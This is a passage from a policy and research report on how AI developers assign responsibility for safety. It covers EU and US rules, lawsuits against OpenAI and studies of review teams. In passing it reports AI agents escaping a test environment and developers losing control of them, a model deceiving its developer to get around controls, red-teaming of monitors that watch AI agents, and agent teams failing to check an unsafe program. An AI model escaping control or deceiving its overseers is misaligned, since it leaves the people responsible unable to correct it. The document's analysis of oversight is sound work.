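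A company that doesn't sign the Code must still comply with the AI Act and show in some other way that it does. For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code, though following it doesn't conclusively prove that they comply with the Act. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding information and recalling models, began on 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

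Signatories also accept deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. They have two days after learning of their model's involvement in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. If the voice companion's model were powerful enough for the Code to apply, a teenager's breakdown might fall into the last category, so a complaint to a support agent would need to reach whoever files the reports. The company would have to describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed, but the Code doesn't expressly require it to say who approved the feature or who had objected to it.

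### Holding a developer to its own framework

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), these large developers must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act's threshold for catastrophic risk is roughly the same as the one in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage), and the incident must involve, for example, a weapon of mass destruction or a model that escapes control.

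The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters. One is "internal governance practices to ensure implementation" of the rest. Another is how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. A developer could meet both requirements with either a committee drawn from eight functions or one executive using a checklist.

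The duty to comply matters more than the list. Before SB 53, a chief executive who ignored the company's framework broke a voluntary promise, but now the company may be breaking the law. SB 53 also prohibits the company from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a watchdog claimed OpenAI had violated the Act in connection with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, which OpenAI denied.

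A developer can still rewrite a rule that has become inconvenient, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Act would therefore not have prevented a change like Anthropic's in February 2026, though it makes such changes hard to carry out quietly.

SB 53 requires developers to report only serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. They must report theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which no one is known to have been hurt, might not have qualified. Under the European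 Code, a cyberattack by a model can trigger the five-day deadline even if no one is injured.

New York's RAISE Act now closely resembles SB 53. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed amendments on 27 March 2026. Unlike SB 53, the act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The office could perhaps add rules about responsibility inside companies. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts New York's penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with a cap of $1 million per violation in California.

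Both state laws face some federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

### Protection for employees who speak up

SB 53 may help an engineer who thinks a model's safeguards are too weak but has no breach of company policy to report. It protects "covered employees" who have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report their concerns to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. The developer may not retaliate or use a contract to silence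 them, and an employee who sues successfully can recover legal fees. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

These rights protect an engineer who raises a concern, but they don't let the engineer hold up a release. They are also little use to the youth policy manager who opposed the voice companion's daily messages, because dependence among teenagers is not a catastrophic risk under the Act. California's general whistleblower law covers reports of legal violations, so it would not cover the manager's objection to a lawful launch.

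In Europe, the Code treats the absence of retaliation as a sign of a healthy risk culture. Its drafters thought existing law didn't adequately protect AI whistleblowers, and in July 2025 they urged the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel for them.

### Duties on companies and on people

The duties in the Code and SB 53 fall on the company. A signatory to the Code may appoint its head of research as a risk owner, but the company still answers to the Commission for the commitments it made. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to name an accountable executive.

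Neither requires engineers, researchers, product managers, policy staff and lawyers to make a decision together. The Code comes closest, since its standard arrangement requires an executive from research or product, another from outside both, and an auditor. But unlike a cross-functional team, it separates these people so that they can check one another. It also assigns no specific role to policy staff or lawyers.

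OpenAI has a more specific obligation. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter item based on reporting by Politico, says that the company signed a binding agreement with Bonta when it restructured in 2025. The agreement required, among other things, that an internal committee review each model's safety and security. If the summary is right, California has required one developer to have a safety review body, through an agreement rather than a statute.

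### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much broader than SB 53. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants, plus 100 "Does", placeholders for defendants the plaintiff may identify later. It names no executive as a defendant.

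The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, misled the public about its safeguards and failed to comply with its own internal policies. It blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

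OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company said it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions, and engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

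The complaint attributes nearly everything to "OpenAI" as a whole. For instance, it alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped the test environment in the weeks before the attack. Whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them may not matter much to its liability, but it matters a lot to anyone designing a safety team. Staff may have seen the signs and had a superior dismiss them, which would be a failure of escalation, or no one may have been looking, in which case there was nothing to escalate.

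Bonta is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant. It would be far higher if the court counted every user whom OpenAI had misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up its profits from the challenged practices and a judge to order the company to change them. Such an order could control how OpenAI organises its testing more closely than SB 53 does.

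Florida's suit of 1 June 2026 names an individual, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, as well as five OpenAI companies (PPC Land, 2026). The state accuses them of marketing ChatGPT to children while suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Cases like this are probably a bigger legal threat to the voice companion's developer than SB 53, because they rest on general law, such as negligence and deceptive trade practices, and don't require a catastrophe.

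### Stronger safety staff or more paperwork

Legal duties can give safety staff an argument that doesn't depend on persuading anyone about the risk. A safety adviser who objects to skipping a test can point out that the published framework requires the test and that skipping it may be illegal. The company's lawyers then have a reason to take the adviser's side. Signatories to the Code also commit to keeping track of key decisions in case the AI Office asks, which makes it riskier to overrule an adviser without a good reason. The Code's provisions on resources could help a safety team compete with researchers for computing power.

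However, a company can meet many of these duties by producing documents. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which the evaluation organisation wrote from the perspective of a hypothetical developer, includes a section on responsibility for risks. It is a useful template, but it also shows that a framework can look complete even when no company exists to carry it out. Writing frameworks, model reports and annual assessments may also take staff away from testing models.

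SB 53 may discourage precise commitments. A developer that promises its head of safety a veto could break the law by overriding it, whereas a promise of "appropriate internal review" is much harder to break. The maximum penalty for a violation is no more than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so the threat of bad publicity probably matters more than the fine.

The paperwork objection seems weaker against the Code, which at least describes an arrangement that a regulator can check against who actually holds each post. Checking takes staff, however, and the drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They warned that its existing experts were constantly working to urgent deadlines. There is no direct evidence yet on whether any of these rules reduce incidents. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the Commission has had its enforcement powers for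 about four months.

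## Arguments for and against dividing responsibility

The European Code assigns separate jobs, while a cross-functional team shares the work, and the two approaches reflect different ideas of how companies fail. Sharing the work among more functions makes sense if harms get through because nobody sees the whole product, but it could make matters worse if they get through because everyone assumes a colleague is dealing with the problem.

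### The case for sharing

The argument for sharing ownership depends on three claims: many harms come from interactions that no single function sees, an early fix costs less than a late one, and the people who build a system are the ones who can change it.

The voice companion illustrates the claim about interactions. Its warmth, memory and daily messages might each be fairly harmless alone, and no one function controlled all three. According to workplace research that Schiff and colleagues cite, engineers tend to look for physical harm rather than social, emotional or economic harm. Social scientists may raise questions about inequality that are too broad for engineers, who need some measure of fairness to build into a system. Interactions can also cross company boundaries. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an update to a base model can pass new errors into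 another company's product without that company knowing.

This is a good reason to bring several kinds of knowledge into a review, but a weaker reason to make several people answer for the result. A head of product could consult every function and still be the only person accountable.

The claim about early fixes is plausible, though there is little direct evidence of how much they save for AI products. A product manager can drop the daily messages from a plan in a minute, but dropping them after launch would mean giving up usage that the company has begun to count on. Checking before an incident can take few people and little time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. But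 dependence on the companion develops over weeks of use, so even a well-informed design meeting might have missed it.

Only the engineers can remove the daily messages, but they may not have the authority to do so. Schiff and colleagues note that engineers can have limited influence in their own companies, and may expect managers or social responsibility staff to deal with a product's wider effects.

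Another argument for joint accountability comes from economics. A manager who judges staff only on their own measurable output gives them a reason to neglect everything else. Corts (2007) argues that joint accountability gives the manager richer measures of performance, which can make teams worthwhile even when the manager could measure each worker separately. But each worker then bears more risk from what colleagues do. At the companion's developer, a product manager whose bonus depended partly on the safety team's figures for dependence would have a reason to worry about late-night use.

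### When many hands produce a harm

The political theorist Dennis Thompson, who named the many hands problem, pointed out in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that when many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible.

Neither punishing individuals nor punishing only the organisation works well. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) explains that punishing individuals may mean punishing people who could not have prevented the harm, or letting a leader "take responsibility" and suffer nothing. Punishing only the organisation treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent, whatever they did.

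Thompson still thinks that investigators can usually find more individual responsibility than they look for. On the standard view, people are responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Members of organisations often plead that someone else would have done the same thing. If that excuse works for one person, it works for each of the others, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, assuming nobody else had been ready to do the same.

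Ignorance is a limited excuse. Executives can be responsible for a mistake they didn't foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. The head of product could not have known about one 15-year-old who talks until three in the morning, but should have known that daily messages and a growth target make overuse likely. Responsibility is also easier to assign when the outcome is described precisely. "The company sent daily messages to minors without checking their effects" is more useful than "teenagers became dependent" because it identifies who acted.

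Braham and van Hees distinguish responsibility voids from fragmented responsibility. In a responsibility void, several people's actions lead to an outcome for which none of them is responsible. In fragmented responsibility, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. The companion looks more like a case of fragmented responsibility, with researchers answering for its warmth and the head of product for its messages. Finding another person to blame for either feature would not help much, because the company needs somebody to answer for the combination.

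Thompson's remedy is to name overseers in advance, with a duty to monitor how the organisation works and to change it or recommend changes. If they neglect that duty, everyone knows whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the disaster. Thompson admits the irony that this involves still more people, though their responsibilities are defined more precisely. The objection is therefore to vaguely shared responsibility, which a cross-functional team could avoid by giving each member clear duties.

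Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic. In *No One to Blame*, they draw on earlier literature and 27 interviews with AI professionals to argue that some arrangements leave nobody who could explain a decision and face the consequences, however hard people try. An AI agent that acts without human oversight for an operator nobody can identify comes close to this. They accept that changing the arrangement can make accountability possible. The companion's developer seems able to make such a change, since it knows who its staff are and can make one of them accountable.

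### Why people may work less hard together

Economists also worry that sharing responsibility weakens each person's incentive to prevent harm, even when everyone's duties are clear. Suppose a day of extra testing costs a reviewer $500 worth of effort and prevents a $900 loss. If three reviewers share the saving equally, each gains $300, so none does the testing, although the group would be $400 better off if one did.

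Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed the general form of this free-rider problem. The central theorem, as Rasmusen summarises it, is that no contract that divides all of a team's output among its members can induce them to choose the efficient level of effort. The solution needs an outsider who can run a scheme in which the payments don't add up to the output. For instance, the outsider could charge every reviewer the full $900 if the loss occurs. The penalties would total three times the damage, but each reviewer would then rather do the test than let the loss happen.

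Managers may be unwilling to punish a whole team when some members did nothing wrong. Li and Schnedler (2024), in *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, model a manager who has this reluctance and sees only that the team failed. The manager cannot tell who should have stepped forward, and so blames nobody. The members expect this, so nobody steps forward. Declaring one member responsible solves the problem, but only if the manager cannot blame the others.

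That condition is hard to meet. If the chief executive names the head of product as risk owner but can still fire the youth policy manager after a scandal, naming an owner changes nothing under this model. The model also leaves out people who care about the harm itself, as many safety staff presumably do. They may act without any threat of blame.

Similar reasoning applies to backups. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards at nuclear sites after the September 2001 attacks could increase the risks they were meant to reduce. One reason was that guards might shirk, each relying on the others. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) gives the numbers in Sagan's example. A lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together are 84%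 effective, five are only 56% effective, and six are useless.

Bunn replied that the result depends on how much each new guard is assumed to reduce everyone's effectiveness. If each one instead multiplies it by 0.85, five guards together are about 92% effective. With a multiplier of 0.95, the total rises to almost 100% and stays there as many more guards are added. Extra people can also make each other more effective, for example by allowing a rule that any dangerous task requires two people. Bunn had no public data to show which assumption was right, and recommended using mock attacks to find out.

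### What three reviewers catch

The same calculation works for reviewers at an AI developer. Suppose a product contains a harm, and the company catches it if at least one reviewer does. If three reviewers each have a 0.6 probability of catching it, independently of one another, the probability that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.064.

| Assumptions | Arithmetic | Harms caught |
|---|---|---|
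| One accountable reviewer who catches 70% | 0.7 | 70% |
| Three independent reviewers who each catch 60% | 1 − 0.4<sup>3</sup> | 93.6% |
| Three who rely on one another and each catch 30% | 1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup> | 65.7% |
| Three who each catch 60% overall, with 30% of harms invisible to all of them | 0.7 × (1 − (1/7)<sup>3</sup>) | 69.8% |

In the last row, only 70% of harms are visible, so to catch 60% of all harms, each reviewer must catch six-sevenths (0.6 ÷ 0.7) of the visible ones. All three miss the same visible harm only once in 343 times. Together they catch nearly every visible harm, but still slightly fewer harms overall than the single reviewer.

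The probabilities are invented, and the assumption that reliance halves each reviewer's success rate is pessimistic. For three reviewers to do worse than the one accountable reviewer, each would have to fall from 60% to below about 33%. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports experiments in which people who shared the job of checking an automated system found 25% fewer failures than people who worked alone. A drop of that size would leave each reviewer at 45% and the group at 83.4%, well above the accountable reviewer's 70%.

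But the pairs in those experiments did no better than individuals, even when the researchers combined both members' results. If the two checks were independent, a pair should still come out ahead despite the 25% drop, unless a lone worker catches nearly 90% of failures. Either the people working alone caught that many, or the members of each pair tended to find the same failures. When participants expected feedback on their individual performance, they checked about as carefully as people working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals.

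Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, found that the order and visibility of checks also matter. Participants searched images similar to mammograms for rare targets. The second inspector spent significantly less time searching when the first one's marks were visible, but neither inspector slacked when the marks were hidden from the second. Teams of two found more targets than individuals either way, although the blinded inspections also produced more false alarms. A launch review could copy the blinded version by having each function write down its concerns before seeing anyone else's.

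Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, shows what might happen if reviewers choose how careful to be. Let *q* be the chance that one of *n* reviewers misses a harm, *p* the chance that the harm exists, *B* the punishment every reviewer receives if it gets through, and *c*(*q*) the cost of keeping the miss rate down to *q*. A reviewer takes more care until the benefit of a little more equals its cost:

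*p* × *q*<sup>*n*−1</sup> × *B* = −*c*′(*q*)

Adding a reviewer makes it more likely that somebody else will catch the harm, so everyone takes less care and *q* rises, even though each reviewer still faces the full punishment. Multiplying both sides by *q* and dividing by *B* gives the chance that a harm gets past the whole team, *p* × *q*<sup>*n*</sup> = −*q* × *c*′(*q*) ÷ *B*. If halving one's miss rate always takes the same effort, the right-hand side is constant, and a fourth reviewer doesn't change that chance. Extra reviewers lower it if each further halving takes more effort than the last, which seems likely for most kinds of checking.

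The row with invisible harms is a stronger argument for cross-functional teams than the 93.6% figure, because it shows that a team gains most from people who notice different things. A fourth reviewer with the same blind spot would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the 69.8% total. A reviewer from another function who found only half of the invisible harms, and none of the others, would raise it to 84.8%.

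The table also counts a caught harm as a prevented one. If three independent reviewers advised a head of product who acted on 70% of their warnings, the company would prevent only 65.5% of harms.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied how teams of AI agents handle both steps, finding a harm and acting on it. They asked either a single agent or a team of one project manager and eight coders to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less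 for the remaining two.

Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, nor did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with authority for one coder to change anything that made the system unsafe.

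On another task, building a news recommender, the gaps were smaller and diffusion of responsibility explained them less clearly. The agents also had no pay or reputation at stake, and their training encourages them to stick to assigned tasks. The experiment therefore supports naming an owner with real power, but it applies to human staff only by analogy.

### Three lines of defence at an AI developer

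*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how an AI developer could adopt the three lines of defence. The lines correspond closely to the ownership, monitoring and assurance roles in the European Code.

The first line owns the risks, and responsibility within it rises from project leads to an executive such as the chief technology officer. Schuett advises against splitting responsibility between executives at the top, because that can dilute it. In the second line, risk and compliance staff help first-line managers and challenge their decisions, and a chief risk officer alone is accountable for the risk management process. The third line is internal audit, which reports directly to the board.

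The head of product would own the risk that teenagers become dependent on the voice companion. The chief risk officer's staff would help choose a measure of dependence and challenge the head of product if it rose. Auditors would later check whether anyone had looked at the figures and acted on them, and would tell the board if no one had.

Schuett would generally not give the second line's job to technical safety, ethics or policy teams, because they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. But these teams probably understand the AI models best. A standard criticism of the three lines model is that the staff who challenge managers lack the skills to do so, and leaving out safety researchers could make this worse.

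Critics also say that managers in the first line gain from taking risks, and that the staff who monitor them are close enough to them to adopt their attitudes. Those staff may not realise that they see only what the managers choose to show them. Others object that the extra layers are slow and expensive, or give a false sense of security. Schuett quotes a version of the many hands problem: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

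Schuett accepts that these weaknesses are real but does not think they justify rejecting the model. Its main advantage is that it gives a company a systematic way to find risks that nobody is managing, or that two teams each believe the other is managing. Critics object that able and willing people matter more than structure, and Schuett replies that a company needs both. If internal auditors intervene too late or side with management, as critics complain, the fault lies mainly in how the company set up the audit and which auditors it chose.

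That last reply may be right, but it makes the model hard to test, since its defenders can blame any failure on poor implementation. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the three lines reduce risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones, though perceived risk could fall without any change in actual harm.

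Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish audits of a model's behaviour from audits of the company's security systems and audits of its governance, such as who can override a release decision. Auditing the model gives the most direct information about danger, but it needs scarce experts and its findings go out of date quickly. Governance audits are cheaper and their findings last longer. Timing is a problem for any audit, because major models appear roughly every 110 days and a yearly audit could miss three of them.

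A company may also have an audit department that never examines AI risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Microsoft's published framework at 50% for internal audit, because it was unclear whether the auditors assessed controls on AI risk or only checked that staff had followed procedure. The framework scored 0% for designating people to challenge management on risk. These scores measure what the document describes, and Microsoft may do more in practice.

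### Access and distance

The three lines model leaves open whether safety staff should work within product teams or in a central team. Embedded staff see features early but share the product team's incentives. Central staff are more independent, but they may learn of a feature late and be ignored.

Thompson sees this as a conflict between overseers' need to be free from pressure and their need to know the organisation well. Much of that knowledge comes from years inside the organisation and from friends who pass on information, so overseers who know more may also depend more on the people they oversee.

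*Adopting Embedded AI Through an Innovation Team* (2026) describes a large Norwegian financial organisation in which a separate team built an AI feature for a permanent product team to take over. The separate team's independence helped it to experiment, but adoption then depended on a product team in another location with different plans and priorities. The study did not concern safety, but safety staff who develop a good safeguard outside the product group could have the same difficulty getting it adopted.

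Companies can try to combine the two. Charnock and colleagues propose that outside evaluators work inside developers with access similar to employees', while keeping editorial control of their reports and a route to the board. Another attempt is NASA's independent technical authority, which gives engineers a line of approval separate from project managers. Outside evaluators still depend on the access the developer gives them. When METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, they could not query the model involved.

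The disagreement is partly about whether safety staff more often learn about a harm too late or know in time and fail to stop it. The two answers lead to different predictions.

| Evidence | If access matters more | If distance matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Central staff say they hear about features too late | Embedded staff say they soften or drop objections |
| Histories of incidents | The people who could have stopped the harm did not know about it | Somebody knew, and a manager with a stake in the product prevailed |
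| Moves of central staff into product groups | More changes before launch and fewer incidents | More harms of the kind that raise usage, with ordinary faults no worse |

The dispute over shared ownership can also be tested. If pooled responsibility is the main problem, investigators should find that several people noticed a harm and each left it to the others. Naming an owner with authority should then help, even without new hires. If blind spots are the main problem, investigators should find that the warning signs were spread across functions and that no one person saw enough of them to recognise the harm. Joint exercises should then uncover harms that the same people miss when they work separately, and a named owner without access to those people would do little good.

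If a developer dissolved a safety team and replaced it with nothing, a later increase in incidents would not show where in the organization the team should have been, because both sides of the dispute over access would expect more harm.

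## What practitioners report in interviews and surveys

Most research on how companies divide responsible AI work is based on interviews and surveys of the people who do it. The broadest review, by Deng and colleagues (August 2026), covers 161 studies. These studies describe obstacles, incentives and workarounds in detail, but contain very little about whether any way of dividing the work prevents harm.

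### How the reviewers chose their studies

The reviewers began with 45 papers they already knew. They then searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations from each relevant paper until they found nothing new. They included peer-reviewed papers from 2018 to August 2025 that reported research with people who work on AI in industry, and left out papers that tested a tool or algorithm without studying its users.

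Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have written papers that met the criteria. This probably helped them find relevant work, but they were also partly summarising their own field.

Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average. Another 28 used surveys, which averaged about 200 respondents, and 26 used workshops, often alongside interviews. Only three observed and questioned people as they worked, and two ran controlled experiments.

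Participants from Asia appear in only nine papers. The reviewers give conflicting figures for the United States (about 80% of papers in one passage and 38% in another), but Americans are the largest group either way. Researchers have mostly talked to machine learning engineers, responsible AI specialists and user experience (UX) researchers, who study how people use a product. The reviewers want more research on product managers, lawyers, policy staff and executives. The lack of research on these groups is a serious gap for anyone asking who can stop a release, since they include many of the people with that power.

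Interviewees are generally reliable about their own working conditions. A safety researcher knows whether she had a week or three months to test a product, whether the work counted in her performance review, and what she did when a manager refused to help. If people at many companies describe the same obstacle, it is probably real.

Practitioners' accounts are weak evidence of whether sharing ownership reduces harm. Someone who persuades a product team to drop a feature never sees what would have happened if the team had kept it. Safety staff may also sincerely overestimate the benefit of a larger safety team, and the product managers who might disagree are rarely in the sample. Surveys that ask executives to count incidents measure outcomes more directly, but they depend on what the executives know and are willing to report.

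Counting committees or training courses doesn't solve this problem. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that simply installing the elements of a safety culture has no predictable effect on risk. Whether they change how a system behaves depends on the authority, incentives and decision-making around them.

### From volunteers to review boards

Studies from 2019 to 2022 mostly describe improvised work. Many developers told researchers they hadn't thought of fairness or transparency as relevant to their jobs. Those who did test a model for unfair results often acted on their own initiative or after a public scandal. Some found biases "by happenstance", and others began an assessment after a chat at the water cooler.

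In late 2019, Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations. They sorted the practices people described into those that were common, those that were starting to appear, and those that people wanted. 14 of the interviewees worked on responsible AI without a team.

| Question | Common in 2019 | Starting to appear | Wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the company act? | After bad press or pressure from regulators | Before problems emerge, through reviews and staff training | Early enough to catch risks before a system goes live |
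| How does it measure success? | By revenue, clicks and similar figures | With company-wide frameworks for assessing risk | By including effects on society in product teams' targets |
| Who is accountable? | Often nobody, because roles are unclear | Several teams, with escalation to managers and internal review boards | Every product team, with a compulsory review before each new feature |
| How does it settle conflicts? | Individuals rely on their own values and contacts | Rigid incentives discourage people from tackling them | Leaders apply the company's stated values |

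The emerging practice in the last row was a step backwards. Companies had begun to replace personal judgement with company-wide incentives, but those incentives still favoured other goals, so staff struggled to justify working on the conflicts they found.

When one interviewee raised a new kind of problem, the response was "Whose job is this?" Others got attention by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. In several companies, volunteers investigated possible bias in models close to release, and only their results persuaded the companies to create full-time teams.

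Studies since 2023 describe a more organised field. Deng and colleagues found more dedicated jobs, regular in-house fairness testing and compulsory checklists. Documenting a model's evaluation counts towards some employees' performance targets. Leading companies have also set up steering committees and cross-functional oversight boards. Most of this evidence compares different people at different times, so some of the apparent change may come from who took part. Vaast, however, interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought AI ethics had become a more important issue.

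The reviewers report that algorithm review boards are still fairly rare and often lack clear authority, resources or a place in the development process. A company could therefore set up a cross-functional board that has no effect on what it releases.

Ahlawat and colleagues, who interviewed staff at eight companies in 2023, found that the more established ones sent products through several checkpoints before release, with named people approving each stage. Senior leaders sometimes read the documents closely enough to question data that looked cherry-picked. Reviewers could require essential fixes before launch and schedule others for later. This process is close to what Rakova's interviewees had hoped for in 2019.

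Most of the 161 studies concern older kinds of AI, such as models that predict whether a borrower will repay a loan. The reviewers say it is unclear whether their findings on accountability and expertise apply to generative AI, and they call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Time pressure at these companies is probably at least as bad, given how often they release major models. But their safety staff may have more influence than a fairness specialist at a social media company did in 2021. OpenAI delayed a model in September 2026 because its own researchers had raised security concerns.

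### Low priority, little time and too few people

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. This figure counts papers, so it doesn't show what share of companies neglect the work. Many of the papers' participants also do responsible AI work themselves and would be the first to notice a lack of support. Still, the complaint appears in studies from 2019 through 2025, even as companies created new roles and committees, so new roles alone evidently don't change a company's priorities.

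Practitioners in many of the studies say their teams are severely understaffed and particularly lack designers, policy specialists and people who deal with users. Companies tend to assign software engineers and data scientists to building the main model, which leaves few people with the technical skills to test it. The remaining staff take on work outside their formal roles, which the reviewers identify as a major cause of burnout. Start-ups have even less to spare because they are often struggling to survive.

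Responsible AI staff often have to fit their work into schedules and budgets set by the people building the model or product. Participants in several studies said they had time only for surface-level checks for bias. Leadership often resisted their work if it would cost money or delay a launch.

A schedule like this limits which harms testers can find. If the voice companion's product team allowed three weeks for safety testing, testers could not check for a dependence that takes two months to develop, and the head of product might not realise it.

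People from different functions may not understand one another even when they work together. Engineers often lack training in explaining test results to designers, managers and compliance staff, while people from law, ethics and design struggle to turn principles into something an engineer can build. More than 120 papers report a lack of expertise, which is as common a finding as low priority and affects even people whose job is responsible AI. In one study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair.

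Unclear ownership is less prominent in the review. It comes up mainly with documentation, which may be nobody's job to maintain, and with products that combine several companies' work. For example, the company that wants to check a model for bias may not have the personal data it needs, because another company runs the app. Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what a company can see of its suppliers' decisions an "accountability horizon".

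These accounts are weak evidence that a lack of time and power causes more trouble than people leaving a harm to one another, because interviews are a poor way to detect the latter. An engineer who assumed a colleague was checking for dependence would not remember it as a failure, and might never learn that nobody had checked.

### Bridging between functions

For *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 practitioners and ran five workshops with 12, six of whom they had already interviewed. The 23 participants came from 17 companies and were mostly data scientists, UX staff, product managers and engineers. All had already worked on fairness with colleagues in other roles.

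Much of the work practitioners described was "bridging", or helping people in different functions understand one another's concerns and agree on how to judge a product. Technical staff tended to evaluate a model by its output, while colleagues closer to users knew what upset people but not how to test for it.

One product manager used regular team meetings to have engineers and product staff go through the model's false positives and false negatives and discuss what each kind of error would mean in use. A data scientist working on healthcare worked with UX researchers to write a glossary that explained fairness measures through real situations. A machine learning engineer at a small consultancy used spare time to write a crash course on fairness, which the company now gives to all new employees.

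At the company that developed the voice companion, bridging would mean asking whether the warmer voice was keeping teenagers awake, which is in no one's job description.

Subramonyam, Im and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice*, explain more generally why this work is necessary. In ordinary software development, designers specify what the user will see and engineers build it, and neither needs to know much about how the other works. This division, called "separation of concerns", saves time.

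In interviews, 21 practitioners from 14 organisations said that dividing work between designers and AI teams works badly, because a model's behaviour depends on its training data and is hard to specify in advance. In one company, an AI team created a detailed system of labels for media content and then asked a designer to fit it into a voice assistant. The labels meant little to users, and the team had to retrain the model. At another company, designers had to invite themselves to the sessions in which experts labelled the training data.

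Successful teams shared details that a strict division of labour would have hidden, which Subramonyam and colleagues call "leaky abstractions". Designers showed engineers raw user data and rough storyboards. Engineers added notes to a designer's screen drawings to explain what the model would do at each point. When one designer asked for a system that could recognise ten facial expressions, the engineers found that three didn't work reliably and offered two others that did.

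These examples are about making products usable, and the study does not measure harm. They support the idea that people in one function can miss a problem because they can't see the details of another function's work. But sharing those details takes time. One engineer complained that designers said they were too busy when invited early, then later objected that they hadn't been involved early enough.

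### Piggybacking on rules that already have force

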